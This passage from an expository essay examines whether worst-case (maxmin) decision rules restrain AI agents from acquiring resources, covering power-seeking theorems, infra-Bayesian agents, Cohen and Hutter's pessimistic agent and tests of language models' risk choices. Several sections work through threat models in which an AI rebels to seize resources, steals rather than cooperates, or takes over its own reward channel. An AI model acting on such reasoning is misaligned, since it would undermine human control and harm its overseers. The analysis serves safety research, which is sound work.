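Now suppose the agent's existing plan yields 12 tasks in L and 10 in H, perhaps because its current equipment works badly in the conditions that suit the server. Without the server, the worst prior is P(H) = 0.7, and the plan is worth 10.6. With the server, the agent completes 13 tasks in either state, less the price. The maxmin agent will therefore pay up to 13 − 10.6 = 2.4, while the expected-utility agent will pay at most 2.1, as before.

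| Tasks without the server | Maxmin agent's highest price | Expected-utility agent's highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 in L, 10 in H | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 in L, 12 in H | 1.8 | 2.1 |

At prices below 1.8, both agents buy from every starting position. Between 1.8 and 2.1, the maxmin agent is more restrained than the other agent unless the server is a hedge. Between 2.1 and 2.4, only a maxmin agent that needs the hedge will buy.

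The size of the agent's exposure determines how many servers it wants. If its plan yielded 110 tasks in L and 10 in H, it would buy 50 servers at a price of 2.2, while the expected-utility agent would buy none. After the fiftieth server, its output would be the same in both states, and it would pay at most 1.8 for another.

The maxmin agent can also be more willing to give up resources than the expected-utility agent. If the rest of its plan were certain, it would exchange a server for 2 certain tasks, just as the maxmin owner sold her asset at 2.0, while the expected-utility agent would keep the server. An agent may need more or fewer resources to move towards certainty.

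### Risk aversion is a different safeguard

Capability alone would not make an AI agent follow the maxmin rule. Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to become expected-utility maximizers, since other agents can fall into sure losses that optimization would weed out. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of this argument. Even if the argument fails, maxmin is only one of many rules that a capable agent might follow, so developers who wanted the maxmin agent's caution would probably have to build it in.

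The nearest published proposal concerns risk rather than ambiguity. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to have the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and a higher α means greater risk aversion. An AI with this utility function maximizes expected utility, so it has Arrow's single switch price and still wants more resources. In the server example, with tasks in place of dollars, α = 0.01 and P(H) = 0.55, it would value the purchase at about 10.095 certain tasks and go ahead.

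Risk aversion matters much more when the stakes are large. Forethought considers an AI that has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe's resources if it rebels. If the AI were risk neutral, humans would have to offer it more than half of those resources to keep it from trying. If it had constant absolute risk aversion of α = 0.01, a promise of about $394 would be enough, even if the AI saw only a 51 per cent chance that humans would keep it.

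Ambiguity aversion alone has a much weaker effect. A risk-neutral maxmin AI that put its chance of success between 30 and 70 per cent would cooperate for a guaranteed share of slightly more than 30 per cent of the universe. If it knew the chance was 50 per cent, it would demand slightly more than 50 per cent, as any other risk-neutral AI would.

Researchers have begun to train language models to be risk-averse. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a character with Forethought's utility function and trained models to behave like it. These models did about as well on the test as models trained on its format, though they never saw that format during training. On two of the four models, character training also generalized better to unfamiliar choices. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* examines whether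 caution learned from small gambles carries over to astronomically large ones. Neither project tries to make models averse to ambiguity.

### Flexible resources have less ambiguous returns

The server in the example has only one use, and its value depends on the state, but many of the resources an AI agent might seek are more flexible. Suppose the server can run two programs. One returns 1 task in L and 3 in H, and the other returns 3 in L and 1 in H. Dividing the server's time equally between them is a perfect hedge that returns 2 tasks in either state, so a maxmin agent whose plans have certain outcomes will pay up to 2 for the server instead of 1.8.

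An expected-utility agent with P(H) = 0.55 would run only the first program and pay up to 2.1. Flexibility reduces the gap between the two agents' prices from 0.3 to 0.1. If the agents could learn the state before choosing a program, the server would return 3 tasks for certain and both would pay up to 3.

Money and computing power are useful for many goals because their owner can decide later how to use them. The argument for restraint therefore applies better to a specialized machine or a speculative investment than to general-purpose resources.

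### Doing nothing may not be safe

An AI agent's present position may be as ambiguous as anything it could buy. Its operators might change its task, or a promised payment might not arrive. Suppose an AI with Forethought's utility function also follows the maxmin rule. It puts the probability that a rebellion would succeed between 30 and 50 per cent, and the probability that humans would pay it for cooperating between 20 and 90 per cent.

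Because utility cannot exceed 1, the worst-case expected utility of cooperating is at most 0.2, however much the humans offer. Rebelling to win enormous wealth has a worst-case expected utility of about 0.3, so the AI rebels. An expected-utility AI that used the midpoints of the two ranges would cooperate for about $130. Ambiguity aversion makes the AI more dangerous here because its worst-case probability of winning is higher than its worst-case probability that the humans keep their promise.

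Forethought raises a related problem for risk-averse AIs that care about something besides payment. An AI that wants paperclips might spend its wages on making them, but this could affect the long-run number of paperclips unpredictably. Taking control might then reduce the variance in that number. Forethought calculates that a slightly higher payment would outweigh this motive for taking control, but the calculation assumes the AI knows the odds.

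Uncertainty that the agent cannot hedge can also remove the no-trade interval, as in Anthropelos and Schneider's model. An AI agent facing such uncertainty would acquire a little of any resource that cost less than its expected return under the reference distribution. Worst-case reasoning can also lead an agent to build up reserves or control its surroundings, which Dow and Werlang's problem does not include.

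### The price may be too low

A maxmin agent acquires a resource priced below its lowest expected value across the agent's priors. Spare capacity on a machine the agent already uses may cost almost nothing, so the agent will use it if it expects at least a small benefit under every prior, even if the size of that benefit is ambiguous.

An agent deciding whether to acquire resources has to weigh the effort, the risk of failure and the opportunities it would give up. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, yet he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Even an expected-utility agent has this reason for restraint. Ambiguity aversion strengthens it when the effort, the lost opportunities or the chances of success are ambiguous.

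Strong risk aversion can make an AI prefer a small, nearly certain gain to a larger, less certain one. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. It cooperates if its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, but steals if α is 0.1. Ambiguity can have the same effect. With α = 0.01, a maxmin AI would steal if it thought the chance of being paid for cooperating might be as low as 9 per cent.

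### Retargetability

The server example concerns a single purchase, but some researchers have tried to prove more generally that agents with most goals would seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued informally that many intelligent agents would pursue resources and survival because these help with almost any final goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) bases its theorem on a property of decision rules called retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of choosing each outcome. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single permutation of the parameter turns every case where the rule favours A into one where it favours B.

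If n different permutations do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new parameter, then at least n times as many versions of any parameter favour B as favour A. This follows by counting, since each version that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two versions that favour A share a partner.

In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, the player might be able to die at once (outcome a) or survive and eat either a cherry (b) or an apple (c). There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so an agent that picks its favourite outcome survives in the other four. Swapping the utility of a with that of b or c turns each case where the agent prefers death into one where it survives.

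Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including one that picks the worst outcome and one that picks at random among outcomes above some threshold. It fails for a "stubborn" rule that chooses option *a* regardless of the parameter.

Retargetability also depends on competence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores a temple and collects treasure. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could make it seek treasure elsewhere. An algorithm that explored more rooms could learn to fetch a sword instead of a key if the designers swapped the rewards for the two. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable.

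Ambiguity aversion does not make an agent stay with option *a*. When outcomes are certain, a maxmin agent chooses exactly as an expected-utility agent does, so it also leaves *a* in four cases out of six. When the options are ambiguous, the counting argument still works if each new option is a relabelled copy of the old one, with the same ranges of probabilities, because swapping the utilities then also swaps the worst cases.

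### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree with choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where each branch has a known probability. Each strategy leads to a lottery over final outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. This definition does not assume that the agent receives rewards over time.

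Tarsney then considers an expected-utility maximizer with a randomly drawn utility function. The draw favours no outcome and rules out no utility function, though it almost never makes the agent indifferent among all outcomes. The table shows how such an agent chooses between two positions under four definitions of "more power". One set lies in the interior of another if every lottery in the first could change slightly in any direction and still belong to the second.

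| The more powerful position's set of lotteries | Probability that the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Contains the other set and more | Above one half |
| Contains the other set in its interior | 1 |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other set and more | At least one half |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other set in its interior | Above one half |

These definitions leave many positions unranked. Suppose four outcomes are possible. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal odds of the other three. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, and an agent that likes only one prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals the way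 the table does.

The chance nodes in all these trees have known probabilities, so a maxmin agent would behave as Tarsney predicts. With ambiguous chance nodes, it can depart from his predictions, most clearly over information. An expected-utility agent can ignore what it learns, so free information never shrinks its set of lotteries, and Tarsney therefore counts information among the things his results cover. But the maxmin agent in the earlier coin example would pay up to 5 cents not to see how the fair coin landed, so a maxmin agent may refuse information even when it is free.

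### Control and gambles

An agent that leaves a gains control if it then chooses between b and c itself, but only takes a gamble if nature chooses. Suppose nature picks b with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The following table, another invented example, compares a maxmin agent's decisions in the two situations.

| Utilities of a, b, c | If the agent chooses b or c | Worst-case value of leaving if nature chooses | Decision if nature chooses |
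|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Stay | 1 | Stay |
| 10, 0, 5 | Stay | 1 | Stay |
| 5, 10, 0 | Leave | 2 | Stay |
| 5, 0, 10 | Leave | 2 | Stay |
| 0, 10, 5 | Leave | 6 | Leave |
| 0, 5, 10 | Leave | 6 | Leave |

The maxmin agent leaves in four cases out of six if leaving lets it choose between b and c, but in only two if nature chooses. Ambiguity explains only part of the difference, because an expected-utility agent that put the probability of b at 0.6 would leave in three cases when nature chose. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not apply to the gamble even for that agent, because a relabelled copy of staying would be b or c for certain, and leaving no longer offers either.

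The counts also depend on the utilities. If they were 10, 1 and 0, the maxmin agent would leave in four cases even when nature chose, because the gamble's worst-case value of 2 would exceed the middle utility. Drawing the three utilities independently and uniformly from the same range makes the comparison less arbitrary. Either agent then leaves with probability two thirds if it gains control. If nature chooses, an expected-utility agent leaves with probability one half and the maxmin agent with probability two fifths.

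The figure of one half agrees with Gallow's proof that, under similar assumptions about random desires, an expected-utility agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. The maxmin agent is more likely to prefer whichever act is less ambiguous. If staying meant an ambiguous gamble between outcomes b and c, and acquiring a resource guaranteed outcome a, the maxmin agent would acquire the resource with probability three fifths.

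With three or more options, even expected-utility agents tend to avoid gambles. Suppose an agent chooses among two certain outcomes and an even gamble between two others, and its utilities for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. It picks the gamble about 30 per cent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 per cent, because the gamble's value is an average of two utilities and so is less often extreme.

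Gallow finds that agents with random desires favour acts that leave less to chance and acts that give them more choices later. These tendencies conflict for plans that seek power, because there are more such plans but each leaves more to chance. Gallow wrote in an online discussion that he did not know which tendency would be stronger. An agent that favours later choices is also not necessarily cautious. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives, so most of its possible plans begin with Russian roulette.

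The distinction between control and gambles is sharper when an agent might gain complete control. Tarsney notes that, for every expected-utility agent, nothing is better than being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. The same is true of a maxmin agent, because complete control removes all ambiguity. How much risk the agent would take to gain complete control depends on what it has now.

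Suppose the attempt gives the agent a utility of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent's present position is worth 5 for certain, it makes the attempt only if the chance of success exceeds 50 per cent under every prior. Now suppose instead that without the attempt the agent will end up with either 10 or 0, and that the probability of 10 lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Its present position is then worth only 2, so it makes the attempt at any known chance of success above 20 per cent. An expected-utility agent that considered 10 and 0 equally likely without the attempt would still require a chance above 50 per cent.

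### Thorstad's criticism of the theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- Such agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

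The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence requires the strongest claim. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The server example shows another way an agent can fail to pursue a useful resource. The server helps in both states, but a maxmin agent with certain plans will not give up 2 tasks for it.

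Thorstad mainly criticizes a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which Turner and Tadepalli later generalized. He first objects that the theorem concerns agents that keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Such agents would not necessarily take control from humans, since an agent could preserve its options to benefit people.

He then imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

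The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If a were split into three outcomes that the agent could choose among, the agent would prefer one of them to both b and c under most permutations of five different utilities. So whether the agent usually leaves depends on how finely the theorist divides the outcomes.

Thorstad's third objection is that permuting an agent's values reveals little about how it will behave. A person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but this does not show that he could easily have had the swapped values. Thorstad expects the training of advanced AI systems to make some values much more likely than others. As evidence that language models understand competing values, he reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer to a hypothetical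 question is weak evidence of what an agent would do, but the objection to counting permutations does not depend on this example.

Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking AI, and Tarsney says he has not argued that real agents' goals are anything like random. The proportions in the examples above, including the maxmin agent's two cases out of six, are therefore not estimates of how often real agents would seek power.

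The contrast between control and gambles holds despite this objection, because it also applies to an agent with known goals. A maxmin agent that assigns utilities of 5, 10 and 0 to a, b and c will give up a if it can then choose b, but will keep a if it would instead get b or c at the ambiguous odds in the example.

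## AI designs that use worst-case expected utility

The maxmin agents in the last section had fixed sets of priors and faced a single decision. A working AI agent would make many decisions and learn between them, so its designers would have to specify how experience changes the set of priors. Infra-Bayesianism handles this differently from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but neither approach produces an agent that simply does nothing.

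### Infra-Bayesian hypotheses

A Bayesian learner usually assumes that one of its hypotheses describes its environment exactly. An AI agent in the real world cannot expect this, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps more complex agents. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, proposed a theory for such agents. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they point out that such an agent can still learn some properties of its environment, for example that every other bit in a sequence is 0.

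An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments that share some property. The agent scores a policy under each hypothesis by its lowest expected utility over the set. It also gives each hypothesis Hᵢ an ordinary prior weight wᵢ, and a policy's overall score is the weighted average

V(policy) = Σ wᵢ × (lowest expected utility of the policy over Hᵢ).

This reduces to the maxmin rule when there is only one hypothesis, and to expected utility when every hypothesis contains a single environment. The full theory uses more general objects than sets of environments, partly so that the agent carries out its original plan after receiving news. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy", but the agent may have no real opponent, in which case it will do better than its worst-case score.

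For a single trade, each end of the agent's no-trade interval is the weighted average of the corresponding ends under each hypothesis. Suppose a risk-neutral agent can trade the asset that pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H, and gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the "open" hypothesis, the probability of H could be anything and could change at any time, so the lower and upper expectations are 1 and 3. Under the "precise" hypothesis, the probability of H is always 0.55, so the expected payoff is 2.1. The agent buys at prices below 1.55, the average of 1 and 2.1, and shorts at prices above 2.55, the average of 3 and 2.1.

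### Would the agent ever act?

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the theory first appeared, some readers worried that such an agent would never do anything. Almost any action would end badly in some imaginable environment, so the agent might keep choosing a "null action" that leaves everything as it is.

A hypothesis does not affect the agent's choice if every policy has the same worst-case utility under it. Suppose the agent gives 5 per cent weight to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including a meteor strike that kills everyone whatever the agent does. The worst case under this hypothesis is the same for every policy, so the agent's ranking of policies depends only on the other 95 per cent.

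This works because the agent gives the meteor hypothesis its own weight. If the agent put the meteor and the normal environments into one set, the meteor would be the worst case for every policy, and the agent would be indifferent among them. If a farewell phone call before the impact had some small value, the agent would give up almost anything else to make it. With a 5 per cent weight on the meteor, it would call only if doing so sacrificed little utility in the normal environments.

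Hypotheses under which acting is dangerous and waiting is not do affect the ranking, so the null-action worry is harder to answer for them. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. If its environment has a regularity it could exploit, and one of its hypotheses describes that regularity, the agent can discover it by experimenting.

The asset example shows how this can happen. At a price of 2.0, the agent above declines a single offer. Now suppose it will receive 1,000 such offers in sequence, and one available policy is to buy every time until it is down 10, then stop for good. Under the open hypothesis, this policy loses at most 10. Under the precise hypothesis, each purchase gains 1 with probability 0.55 and loses 1 otherwise, so the chance of ever being down 10 is at most (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 13 per cent, and the expected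 profit is at least 86. The policy's score is therefore at least ½ × 86 − ½ × 10 = 38, while never buying scores 0. So the agent starts to trade at a price inside its no-trade interval for a single offer.

The reply fails if one mistake can be ruinous. If the agent could lose 1,000 on its first purchase under the open hypothesis, no experiment would be worth the risk, so it would never buy and never get evidence against that hypothesis. A Bayesian agent that assigned enough probability to a ruinous first purchase would also never buy or get that evidence.

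### What the learning guarantees leave open

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that chooses an action and observes an outcome in each round. Each hypothesis gives every action a convex set of outcome distributions. Nature can pick a different distribution from the set each round, and can base its choice on everything that has happened so far. One of the paper's motivating examples is an AI system that manages a share portfolio while other traders learn to exploit it.

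Let v be the highest worst-case expected reward per round that any action offers under the true hypothesis. After T rounds, the agent's regret is

T × v − expected total reward.

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, had already proved a regret bound for hypotheses with a certain linear structure. Appel and Kosoy tightened it so that it grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. In both results, regret grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average shortfall. Appel and Kosoy also proved a √T bound for tasks with several steps, where the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

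AI designs that use worst-case expected utility may need algorithms that take an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which a learner achieves roughly √T regret in polynomial time, but several small generalizations of it are NP-hard. For example, if the possible outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot find its best action efficiently unless P = NP.

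These guarantees allow an agent not to trade, but they don't require it. Suppose the asset costs 2.0 in every round, and the agent's only hypothesis is that the probability of H lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Buying and shorting both have negative worst-case profits, so v = 0, and an agent that never trades has no regret. An agent that trades at first and stops after a small loss also has low regret.

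If the designers add the hypothesis that the probability lies between 0.52 and 0.58, and it is also true, buying one unit guarantees an expected profit of 0.04 per round. Never trading then has a regret of 0.04T, so a successful learner must start to buy. Appel and Kosoy observe that, when several hypotheses are true, a low-regret agent earns on average at least about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees. So whether the agent stays out of the market for long depends on which hypotheses its designers included.

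The same reasoning applies to servers or money. Infra-Bayesianism has no built-in safe position. The agent's benchmark is v, and securing v could mean doing nothing or building up a large reserve. The designers determine which when they specify the rewards and hypotheses, mostly without choosing it directly. A regret bound limits how much reward the agent misses, not the resources it gathers.

A learner may also explore more than the word "worst-case" suggests. In the simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's two algorithms, the learner starts with a very small set of outcomes that it considers possible. It tries actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict, and it enlarges the set when the average outcome falls outside it. Because the set is too small at first, the learner expects its worst cases to be better than they are. It becomes cautious about an action only after bad experience with it, whereas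 Dow and Werlang's investor is cautious from the start.

### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for small problems whose state doesn't change. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two levers. Lever 1 paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step, possibly in response to the agent. The agent always pulled lever 2, which guaranteed an average of 0.4, and would have done so however well lever 1 had paid in the past.

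This is a kind of inertia, although the agent still acts, because both options are actions. If it could also get a guaranteed 0.45 by pulling neither arm, it would do that forever, even though arm 2 yields 0.6 at the midpoint of its range.

Another test measured how much reward an agent loses by being this cautious. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the 0.7 probability also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which but assigned no probability to whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

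| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent learned which arm gave the higher average reward and then avoided it, because Aryal and colleagues had treated whether the world was risky as ambiguous. Had they given the risky worlds a prior weight of 1 per cent, it would have behaved like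 the Bayesian agent in the last row.

### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for worlds where one mistake can be ruinous. It starts with a prior over many world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the history and the agent's next action, and updates this prior by Bayes' rule. At each step, it keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over these models. Raising β enlarges the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

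The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. To decide whether to defer, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour according to their current probabilities, then calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible.

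Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety theorem is that, for any given event that has never happened, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it if β is close enough to 1, even if its designers never thought of the event. The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, and that a program with limited computing resources can detect the event from the agent's history and its latest action.

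To see why, call the event E. The agent's models include one that matches the real world exactly until E happens, after which rewards are zero forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one. If the agent keeps this model in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks an action with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

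If the model's prior weight is w, the theorem's guarantee holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

For w = 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999. No β below 1 can rule out every unprecedented event, because almost anything the agent does is new under some description. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for events whose models have substantial prior weight. Cohen and Hutter's agent is also impractical to compute unless its class of models is very simple.

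### Who supplies the default

Without the mentor, pessimism would not make this agent safe. With β very close to 1, every available action might have a worst-case value of zero. The maxmin rule would then rank them all equally, and Cohen and Hutter's definition breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent could do anything, including cause E. The rule would not favor waiting, because in some model an hour of inactivity could end all reward.

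The mentor's policy is therefore the safe position in this design, and whoever appoints the mentor chooses that position. The theorem does not cover events that the mentor causes, so a reckless mentor could bring about a catastrophe that the agent would have avoided.

The mentor's actions also affect which resources the agent acquires. Suppose nobody has ever bought a server on the agent's behalf. If β is high enough, the agent probably won't be the first to do so. But if the mentor buys one and rewards continue, this refutes the model in which the first server ends all reward, and the agent may then buy many more. Owning a thousand servers would be a separate unprecedented event, with its own model and its own threshold for how high β must be to deter the agent.

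The agent doesn't necessarily copy the mentor's restraint either. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Similarly, an agent whose mentor bought servers only occasionally could end up buying them whenever doing so earned more.

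Cohen and Hutter are especially concerned about an agent that seizes control of its own rewards, which might require controlling a great deal of infrastructure. Suppose the agent considers two models. In the first, its reward is whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard. In the second, its reward is how satisfied its operators are. Taking over the keyboard would earn 1 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while ordinary work would earn 0.6 in both. A Bayesian agent that gave the first model probability 0.7 would expect 0.73 from the takeover and attempt it. The pessimistic agent would value the takeover at 0.1 and keep working.

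Cohen and Hutter offer this argument only as a motivation for pessimism. On its own, it has the same weakness as other worst-case arguments for restraint, because the takeover would look better if ordinary work might earn less than 0.1. The safety theorem does not depend on that comparison. If β is high enough, the agent's set of models includes one in which a first takeover ends all reward, so the agent either finds a better option or defers to its mentor.

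## How language models choose when odds are unknown

The designers of the agents in the last section gave them worst-case rules. Nobody specifies a set of priors for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It might still choose as if it had one, since it learns from human writing and from people's ratings of its answers. Testing this requires choices with unknown odds. It also requires choices with known odds for comparison, because an agent that overweights bad outcomes has a kink at zero even when it knows the odds.

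### Urns with unknown contents

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put Ellsberg's question to models released between 2022 and 2024. Their prompt described the same two urns, with a prize of $20. The model chose an urn for a bet on red, then for a bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times and chose the known urn for both colours every time.

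*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested smaller models that anyone can download: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. A typical prompt offered $30 for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn of 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Prompts varied in their prize, wording and order of options. Most of the models chose the urn with the known ratio nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. A version of Olmo3-7B that answers without first reasoning seemed indifferent between the urns because it mostly followed the order of the options.

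With known odds, Qwen3-4B showed almost none of this caution when it reasoned before answering. It took a gamble when the expected value exceeded the sure amount, and it gave losses about the same weight as equal gains. Aversion to known risks therefore cannot explain its choice of urn. A risk-neutral maxmin agent would make the same choices in both cases, but other kinds of agents might too.

### Ties and textbook answers

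Neither experiment let the models answer that the urns were equally good. An expected-utility agent that considers red and black equally likely is indifferent between the urns, but it will choose the known urn every time if it always breaks ties in favour of known odds. Choosing the known urn 100 per cent of the time therefore does not show a strong aversion to unknown odds.

Raising the prize on the unknown urn would measure the strength of the preference for the known urn. Suppose the known urn pays $30. A risk-neutral maxmin agent whose lowest probability of red is 0.4 switches to the unknown urn only if it pays more than $37.50, whereas an agent that chose the known urn only to break a tie switches at $30.01. Another weakness is that Tak and colleagues' bets all pay on red, so a single prior that made red unlikely could explain the choices. Bini and colleagues ruled this out by offering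 bets on both colours.

A model may also be repeating a famous answer. Papers, textbooks and websites describe Ellsberg's urns and report that most people choose the urn with known odds. Bini and colleagues' prompt closely follows the original puzzle, so a model trained on such text could give the same answer without any general aversion to ambiguity. The answers were also unanimous, which fits this explanation, since some people in every experiment choose differently.

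In Bini and colleagues' other questions, more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more correct answers about probability. Models could have learned both patterns from the published literature, which explains the right answers to probability puzzles but, for Ellsberg's urns, mainly reports what people choose. Bini and colleagues suggest instead that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like. Such training could create a real aversion to ambiguity that would also appear in unfamiliar questions, whereas recall would produce ambiguity-averse answers mainly when a question resembles Ellsberg's.

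Researchers could tell these explanations apart by disguising the urns, for instance as one supplier with a known fault rate and another with an unknown rate. They could also use Jabarian and Lazarus's two-ball gamble, which gives a maxmin agent no reason to avoid the unknown urn. A model that has only learned to avoid unknown urns might still avoid it.

Estimating a model's set of priors from its choices is also difficult. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices between Ellsberg-style urns and measured how reliably they maximized expected utility. The analysis assumes that each model has a single prior, so it cannot detect ambiguity aversion. Helzner explains that the maxmin rule would be hard to fit with the same statistical method because the rule has a kink and the method requires functions without kinks. Smoothing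 the kink would add a parameter that is hard to separate from randomness in the model's choices.

### Gambles with known odds

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the largest recent test of how models choose under known risk. It measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a model treats as equal in value to a gamble. In the basic task, the model chose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with even odds. The model answered each question 50 times, and the study fitted a curve to its answers. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve predicts that the model would choose each option half the time.

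The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, but several recent models had a certainty equivalent of 9.5. They chose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but took a sure 10 tokens over the gamble, so they broke the tie in favour of certainty. Similar tie-breaking could explain some of the urn results.

OpenAI's models became more risk-neutral over time. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on a wider set of tasks. In six of the families, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often. The older models could usually calculate expected values too, but they more often chose based on the details of the story instead of the numbers.

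This neutrality depends on the stakes. In another task, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected value was $10, but it gave up about 8 per cent of the expected value to avoid the gamble at $10 million. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 per cent at $10 and 15 per cent at $10 million.

The 5 per cent is more surprising, because an expected-utility agent with logarithmic utility and $1,000 of other wealth would give up only about 1 cent to avoid the $10 gamble, whereas Opus 5 gave up about 50 cents. Opus 5's preferences may have a kink even when the odds are known, or it may evaluate the payoffs as if it had no other wealth.

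Opus 5 was also the main exception in realistic stories, where most models were close to risk-neutral. It was strongly risk-averse in 6 of the 13 stories, especially those about an AI's own autonomy and influence. Its answers were less stable than those of the other leading models. In the basic task, its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or one at a time.

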